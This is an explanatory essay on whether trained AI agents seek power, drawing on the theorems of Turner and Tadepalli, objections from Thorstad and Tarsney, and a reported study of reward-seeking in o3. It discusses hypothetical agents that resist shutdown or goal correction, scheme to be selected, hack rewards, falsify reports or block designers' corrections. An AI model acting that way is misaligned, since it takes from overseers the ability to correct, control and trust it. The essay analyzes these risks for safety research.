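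The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that favors the smaller set of outcomes and can't be redirected away from it. An agent that always chooses death is an example, because no rearrangement of utilities changes its choice. The theorem still applies to an agent that ignores its goal by picking one of the three outcomes at random, because that agent survives two thirds of the time and so doesn't need to be redirected. An agent that only imitates people has no goal to change, so whether it stays active depends on what those people do.

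Designs that stay close to a trusted policy fall in between. Suppose people shut a machine down 98% of the time, have it fetch an apple 1% of the time, and have it fetch a cherry 1% of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ can at most double the probability of any action, so it shuts down at least 96% of the time regardless of its goal. With a KL penalty, the result depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. If shutdown scores 0, the cherry 5 and the apple 10, the agent shuts down about 96% of the time at $\beta = 10$ but less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A satisficer that draws from the same human distribution never shuts down if shutdown scores below its threshold, because it keeps drawing until it gets an action that meets the threshold.

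Heitzig, whose aspiration-based agents aim for a target instead of a maximum, accepts that the argument applies to satisficers and quantilizers. But he suspects that it assumes the agent chooses at random among acceptable plans, whereas he wants the agent to choose using explicit safety criteria. The proof requires the agent to consider only expected utility, not to choose at random, so it doesn't cover an agent that also checks how a plan affects safety. Heitzig suggests measuring how much power or control the agent has at each step, so that it can prefer plans that give it less. Counting all the states an agent could reach is often impractical, so such measures would have to be approximations, and their value depends on whether they capture the kinds of power that matter.

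### Counting goals and weighing them

The theorem counts possible goals without weighting them by how likely an agent is to have them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the problem with a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four options are crimes, so three quarters of the ways to rearrange the person's values favor a crime. We can infer very little from this about what the person will do, because the values people get from upbringing and learning aren't random.

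The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If Pac-Man's death could lead to any of three screens, and the agent assigned each its own utility, death would be the best outcome in three fifths of the possible orderings. Thorstad makes a similar point with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the theorem's logic, most goals would lead agents to enter Dreamland and count sheep there, so designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, then the number of states no longer matters, and it is unclear why it should matter for shutdown.

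This is a strong objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but a weaker one to the informal argument that staying active is useful, because that argument concerns what an agent can do for its goal and doesn't rely on a count. For example, an agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so from Dreamland either.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals for which an agent's behavior in training was optimal. These goals can assign any rewards to states the agent has never visited. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to $n$ other states, each of which it can revisit indefinitely. If it values future rewards almost as much as immediate ones, staying active is the better choice under at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals, or 90% for $n = 9$.

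The result depends on several strong assumptions. The agent must have learned a goal, and each goal that fits its training must be equally likely. Rewards can't be negative, so the agent never has a reason to shut down to avoid a penalty. The agent also can't return from the new situation to any state it saw in training, so its training doesn't limit what the rewards ahead could be. A system trained on many varied situations would probably carry over more of what it had learned.

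Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often can't say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, one option might offer more money and another more information. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful if an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

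Even if an agent does tend to seek power, it won't necessarily cause a disaster. Thorstad points out that most people want money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. To conclude that an agent would disempower humanity, we need to know how much it values power compared with what it would have to give up.

### Short searches and long ones

Turner and Tadepalli don't analyze keep-if-better loops, but their definition suggests that a loop becomes easier to retarget the longer it runs. They make a related argument about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects items from different rooms. A well-known learning algorithm from 2015 explored so poorly that it never left the first room, and no change in the rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms may find a sword there. If it stays in the first room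 because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it go to the sword instead. Better algorithms are more useful partly because people can direct them to more outcomes, which is also why the theorem applies to them.

An elitist search might choose among ten policies in a row, of which only policies 4, 5 and 6 allow people to switch the agent off. The search starts at policy 5 and proposes a neighboring policy at each step. After one proposal it must be at policy 4, 5 or 6, so the agent allows shutdown no matter how the designers score the policies. With unlimited time and occasional large jumps, the search ends at the highest-scoring policy, which resists shutdown in 70% of the possible rankings.

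The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling. If a language model resists shutdown in one answer out of a million, and the goal rewards resistance, it would take about 700,000 samples to have an even chance of getting such an answer. Small steps and early stopping therefore delay this kind of power-seeking by keeping the search near its starting point. They help only if the starting point is safe, and they help less if a language model that can read the goal proposes the changes.

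### Whether agents want their reward

Designers can set the goal that a search uses to select a policy, but the policy it keeps need not share that goal. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't by definition produce agents that want reward. When an agent receives a reward, training strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent that gets a reward each time it leaves a maze may learn to look for exits without representing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli write that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

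Critics replied that training still favors agents that aim for reward. If an agent understands how its graders work, choosing whatever they will reward earns at least as much as doing the task, and more whenever the graders make mistakes. Turner answered that the same argument would wrongly predict that people mainly try to have as many descendants as possible, because evolution selected them for having offspring. An agent also can't learn from a strategy it never tries.

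Another objection is that language models have already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They can think about reward early on, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner later accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than it seemed in 2022, but still distinguishes it from most of what people call reward hacking. A model that hardcodes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution to its task, but this doesn't show that reward is its goal.

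Behavior alone rarely settles the matter, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to change what a model believed its graders wanted:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward one style of code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers a different style.
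3. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
4. They asked both copies to write code and measured how much more often the style appeared when the graders were supposed to like it.

The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, applied this to several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The model sided with the graders more as training went on, while its preferences among other authorities changed little. In two tests of honesty, the late model's willingness to break a promise or falsify a report depended much more than the early model's on what it believed graders rewarded. To check the method, the researchers tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack its rewards. For one coding style, its gap in favor of the graders was 86 percentage points, compared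 with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its graders, although it comes from a single training run. It supports the critics' expectation but doesn't refute Turner's claim that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues note that they can't tell from their measure whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

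### Different motives with the same score

That ambiguity affects any search that selects policies by their behavior. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that several rival predictions about what AI systems will want have the same justification, which is that a system with those motives would do well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three such kinds of motive:

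- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants to be selected because that will give it power to pursue some other long-term goal.
- A kludge follows a collection of habits that scored well in training, such as flattering users or hardcoding test cases.

Even the first kind covers several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, and argues that similar motives are about as plausible but carry different risks.

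If three policies with these motives behave identically during a test, a keep-if-better loop gives them the same score. Requiring a larger margin or a more careful measurement doesn't help, because there is no difference to measure. A limit on KL divergence has the same weakness if developers calculate it only in situations where the policies act alike. The loop then keeps whichever policy it finds first, or whichever is easiest to reach by small changes.

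### Cautious searches that find planners

A cautious search can select a policy that is itself a maximizer, such as a chess program edited by a keep-if-better loop. Hubinger and colleagues discussed this possibility in 2019 as "learned optimization". Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a highly capable agent might come to use its own model of the world to pursue goals represented inside its network, and that different training rewards would produce different internal goals.

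A search may favor policies that plan if its tasks vary. Suppose an agent has to solve a thousand mazes. A policy made of memorized routes needs a separate improvement for each maze, while one that can plan a route may solve them all. If a change makes the policy slightly better at planning and raises its score, the search keeps it.

The planner's goal can also differ from the one its designers intended. If every exit in the training mazes is green, a policy that looks for exits and one that looks for green objects get the same score. In a new maze with a green trash can, a memorized route would fail, but a planner could competently find its way to the trash can.

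*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a more alarming version. Agents trained on many tasks learn to plan, and they learn goals that include staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions, because these helped during training. As the agents become more capable, they take power from people to pursue those goals. Turner calls the scenario implausibly specific and offers it only as an illustration.

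### Whether an agent would accept a new goal

If a search has selected a policy with the wrong goal, an ordinary keep-if-better loop makes this easy to correct in principle, because the score lies outside the agent. The designers change the score, and the loop starts replacing the old policy with ones that do better on the new measure. The old policy cannot affect this unless it can influence the test or write its own successor.

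By contrast, an agent that judges changes by its current goal has a reason to keep that goal. Tarsney gives the standard argument. If someone changes an agent from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the original agent has a reason to prevent the change. Armstrong's satisficer, however, had a reason to rewrite itself as a maximizer because that would help it meet its threshold.

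Modification-Considering Value Learning, the method that protects an agent from false rewards by testing new experiences against its current values, seems to have this problem. Suppose a robot has learned that apples are worth one point each, but its designers now want cherries instead and start rewarding them. The robot's reward model doesn't expect this, so the robot runs its test, which compares a copy that learns from the new reward with one that doesn't. The first copy would pick eight cherries and two apples, and the second would pick ten apples. These choices score 2 and 10 under the robot's current values, so it discards the correction. This is an inference from the acceptance rule, not an experimental result, but the rule can't distinguish a correction from a hack, because both are unexpected rewards that would make the agent do less of what it now values.

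With a less demanding test, the robot would accept more corrections. If it accepted any change that still yielded at least two apples, it would accept this one, but it would also accept many hacks. Designers could instead give the robot a goal that includes following their corrections. That works only if the search produces such a goal, and designers may not be able to tell from the score whether it did.

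An agent that plans ahead might also avoid situations that would change its goal. Turner imagines an agent that has learned to value raspberries and can enter a maze containing a blueberry with a much larger reward. If it ate the blueberry, training would make it seek blueberries, so it stays out of the maze to keep getting raspberries. A critic objected that an agent able to predict the effect of training could also predict the large reward, and would go and get it. Which of them is right depends on whether the agent chooses by predicted reward or by the values it has already learned.

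Turner expects most goals to conflict with people's goals, and concludes that a highly intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. This conclusion relies partly on the counting argument, so Thorstad's objections apply to it too. To limit the damage an agent does before it is corrected, Turner's dissertation proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalizes the agent for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals, which can even be random. A factory robot with this penalty would tend to avoid breaking expensive equipment, since broken equipment makes many other tasks harder. If its designers later noticed that they had given it the wrong goal, the right one would still be achievable, though the penalty alone wouldn't make the robot accept it. Because the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, it also discourages the agent from collecting power.

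Designers could let their corrections bypass the agent's test. But if the agent can plan far enough ahead, it may then serve its current goal best by preventing the designers from sending corrections.
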